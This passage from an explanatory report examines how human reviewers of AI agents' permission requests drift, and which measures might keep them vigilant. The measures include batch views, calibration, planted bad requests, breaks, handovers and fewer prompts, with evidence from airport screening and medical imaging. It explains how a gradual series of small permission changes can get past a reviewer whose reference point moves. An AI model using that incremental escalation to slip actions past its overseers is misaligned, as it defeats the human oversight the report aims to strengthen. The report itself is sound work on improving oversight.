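The employers also had no earlier decision to defend. A reviewer who sees 600 beside 666 may have approved 664 ten minutes earlier, so the display could correct the comparison without making it less awkward to refuse. The display also can't help a reviewer who doesn't read it.

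The main drawback is that somebody has to maintain the starting point. If the team decides that the monitoring tool needs access, later prompts should measure changes from 640. But if every approval resets the starting point, the prompt again shows only the last step. Mitchell and colleagues propose letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. That would reveal the move from 600 to 666 only if all four changes fell in the same batch.

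### Re-marking agreed cases

Calibration addresses standards that have shifted without the reviewer noticing. An examination board has senior examiners agree on marks for some scripts, gives those scripts to each marker during the marking period, and compares the results. It is uncertain how much this corrects drift. The Californian raters whose team leaders passed on feedback moved towards the average, but some of that movement may have been regression to the mean.

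The more scripts a calibration exercise uses, the smaller the drift it can detect. Suppose a marker's scores scatter around the agreed ones with a standard deviation of 2 marks. Over 10 scripts, the marker's average is uncertain by about 1.2 marks either way, so a drift of one mark could easily pass unnoticed. With 40 scripts, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 marks.

A team that supervises agents could keep a set of old requests with agreed answers and have reviewers decide them again every few weeks. The set should include borderline requests, such as one to give a file meant to be private 640 permissions, which let its group read it. In Levari's experiments, people's judgements moved on ambiguous items and stayed much the same on clear ones, so a check with only outrageous requests could miss drift.

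Agreeing on the answers used for calibration takes several people's time, and reviewers may remember what they said before. It is worse if the people who set the answers have also drifted, because calibration then spreads their standard to everyone else. Keeping the original answers, with dates and reasons, would at least make that drift visible.

### Planting bad requests

Airports show screeners fake threats throughout the day using threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a prerecorded picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who presses the button for a suspected threat learns immediately whether it was a fake. The main purposes are to measure how well screeners detect threats and to counter the tendency to miss things that rarely appear.

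*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system aimed to add one to 2.9% of bag images. The average detection rate rose past 90%, but screeners may have come to recognise the fake images. No group worked without them, so the rise doesn't show that using them made anyone better at finding real threats.

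The airport also sent people through with actual prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of these, a lower rate than for the fakes. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item. Planted items can therefore help identify weaker reviewers, but scores on them can overstate how well reviewers detect real problems.

Planting also raises the apparent rate of threats, which could change how often reviewers report them without improving judgement. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of rare and common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's reluctance to report one was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, didn't reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts in reluctance, so the true average may be lower. On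 this evidence, planting should make reviewers readier to refuse requests but no better at telling bad ones from good ones.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a direct test of that prediction. Under the usual protocol, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. Under the new one, a single person did the first search, and the time saved was used to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants, mostly undergraduates, knew about the extra images and got feedback on them. When the targets looked roughly like tumours, participants found more of them under the new protocol, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and the ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same.

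Professionals may gain more. The same paper cites one study of cervical cancer screeners and another of baggage screeners, in which bursts of common targets improved sensitivity as well, but the benefit wore off within a few dozen trials. In an earlier experiment, extra targets helped only if they belonged to the same category as the rare one. Showing a water bottle in 44% of trials did not improve detection of a gun that appeared in 1%. By analogy, planting commands that delete databases may not help a reviewer notice a file whose permissions are too wide.

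Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a shift towards reluctance almost one standard deviation larger, probably because such feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. An agent's reviewer should be told about planted requests they missed, but confirming each harmless approval could make them less vigilant.

Planting bad requests also makes a suspicious request more likely to be a test. If one of 1,000 real requests is bad and the company plants 30 more, 30 of the 31 bad requests are tests. A reviewer who learns this may stop treating a suspicious request as an emergency. Buser and colleagues describe a related risk at airports, where a screener told that no fake threat is present may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

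### How many planted requests it takes

Suppose a company plants 20 bad requests over some weeks and a reviewer catches 14. The detection rate is 70%, but with so few items the true rate could be quite different. Wilson's formula gives a range for it, where p is the observed rate, n the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 48% to 85%. If the reviewer then catches 12 of the next 20, the rate has fallen by 10 points, a drop that chance could easily produce.

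To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly this many planted requests in each of the two periods:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The last column of the table assumes 200 requests a day, of which 3% are planted, or six a day.

| Fall in detection | Planted requests per period | Working days per period |
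|---|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 353 | 59 |
| 70% to 50% | 91 | 16 |
| 70% to 40% | 40 | 7 |

For one reviewer, planted requests can reveal a collapse within a few weeks, but a gradual fall of 10 points takes about six months of work to confirm. A team of 20 could reach 353 planted requests with 18 each. That would detect a shift in the team's average, but it could miss individual changes if some members became laxer while others became stricter.

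Ranking reviewers also takes more than 20 items. In the airport data, 93 fake threats gave a reliability of 0.7 in the first half-year, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Buser and colleagues found that the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length, fitted their data well. If 93 fakes give a reliability of 0.7, the formula predicts about 0.33 for 20 fakes (k = 20/93), so two thirds of the variation between reviewers' scores would be noise. More fakes are needed when nearly everybody catches them, and by the last half-year it took 189 to reach 0.7.

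The airport's system recorded no usable false-alarm rate, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity. A company could calculate it by also planting harmless requests that look alarming. If a reviewer's refusal rate fell from 70% to 60% for bad requests and from 20% to about 13% for harmless ones, the reviewer would have become laxer but no less able to tell the two apart.

To detect a moved reference point, the company would have to plant whole gradual series as well as sudden requests.

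### Breaks and handovers

Trials with baggage give little support to the European rule that airport screeners take a ten-minute break or change tasks after inspecting X-ray images for 20 minutes. The rule probably comes from research on vigilance like Mackworth's. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* describes a simulated hour of screening in which one group rested for ten minutes after every 20 and another worked straight through. Performance didn't fall in either group, though those who took breaks felt less distress.

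Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, then tested longer sessions at a working airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. In the longer sessions, detection of fake threats fell over time when the workload was high, but not when it was low or average. An earlier analysis by Meuter and Lacherez, which they cite, had similar results. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

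The screeners in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, and averaged 35 minutes, so the result may not apply to people who have to keep working. It still suggests that the pace of requests matters at least as much as the time since the last break. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that mammogram readers, who also control their own pace, mostly improved over a batch. Evidence from other jobs is less consistent. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review, describes the findings on how long people can work without a break as apparently contradictory.

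A break has little downside if the agent can wait. If its requests pile up, the reviewer returns to a backlog and may rush through it. The screeners detected less when they rushed.

A new reviewer might restore a reference point that has moved, which rest won't do. In the series where each step goes 0.8 further and every reviewer has a tolerance of 5, suppose a new person takes over after every five steps and starts from the original rule. The second reviewer accepts step 6, which is 4.8 from the rule, and adapts to the steps that follow. The third refuses step 11, which is 8.8 from the rule. A single reviewer would never have stopped the series. But the handover fails if the newcomer reads the last few approvals and takes them as the rule, as new managers at NASA could do with the O-rings. Newcomers should see the rule before the history.

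They also lack knowledge. A reviewer who doesn't know why the monitoring tool needs to read the file may refuse a harmless request or rely on the agent's own explanation. Auditing faces the same trade-off. American law requires the partner leading a listed company's audit to hand over after five years but lets the audit firm stay, so that colleagues who know the client can remain.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two reviewers made mistakes independently. If each missed 30% of bad requests independently, both would miss only 9%. In the research on rare targets that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reviews, however, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Two reviewers who both expect every request to be sound are likely to make the same mistakes.

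### Fewer prompts, or different ones

Removing routine prompts reduces the workload and the repetition that leads people to stop reading. It also makes bad requests more common among the rest. If one request in 1,000 is bad and software handles 950 of the harmless ones, the reviewer sees one bad request in 50, which should make them more willing to refuse.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces the human reviewer, so its better record on the planted commands doesn't show whether people read more carefully when they get fewer prompts.

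Fewer prompts could even make drift easier. In the moving-reference model, harmless actions between permission requests kept pulling the reference point back. If software approves those actions silently, the reviewer sees only the permission requests, and the reference point can keep shifting with each one. A team that filters prompts therefore has more reason to show reviewers the total change.

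Varying how prompts look is a remedy for habituation, which can spread from familiar notifications to warnings that resemble them. A request to open a file to new accounts could have a different layout from a request to read a document. Changing the appearance at random would be less useful, because reviewers could no longer recognise the kind of request from its layout and would take longer to read each new design. Neither kind of variation corrects a reference point that has moved, because a reviewer who reads the permission change "664 to 666" in an unfamiliar colour still compares 666 with 664.

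### Matching measures to causes

Mitchell and colleagues have proposed several of these measures for people who oversee AI agents, and the last column marks those as "proposed". They present these measures as ideas drawn from other research, not as results of trials with overseers.

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Nearest evidence | People who oversee AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the total change | Moved reference point, unnoticed change | Joint evaluation of job candidates | Proposed, as a view of a whole batch |
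| Re-mark agreed cases | Moved standard | Feedback during essay marking | Proposed, as audits of past decisions |
| Plant bad requests | Rarity of bad requests, lapses of attention | Fake threats in baggage, extra targets in simulated scans | Tested by Anthropic as a measurement, proposed as a trigger for breaks or retraining |
| Take breaks | Tiredness | Baggage screening for up to an hour | Proposed |
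| Hand over to a fresh reviewer | Moved reference point, commitment | The moving-reference model only | Proposed, as shifts and rotation |
| Cut routine prompts | Habituation, overload | Clinicians' responses to repeated reminders | Tested by Anthropic as a replacement for the reviewer |
| Vary the prompts | Habituation | Responses to repeated and lookalike warnings | Suggested by analogy |
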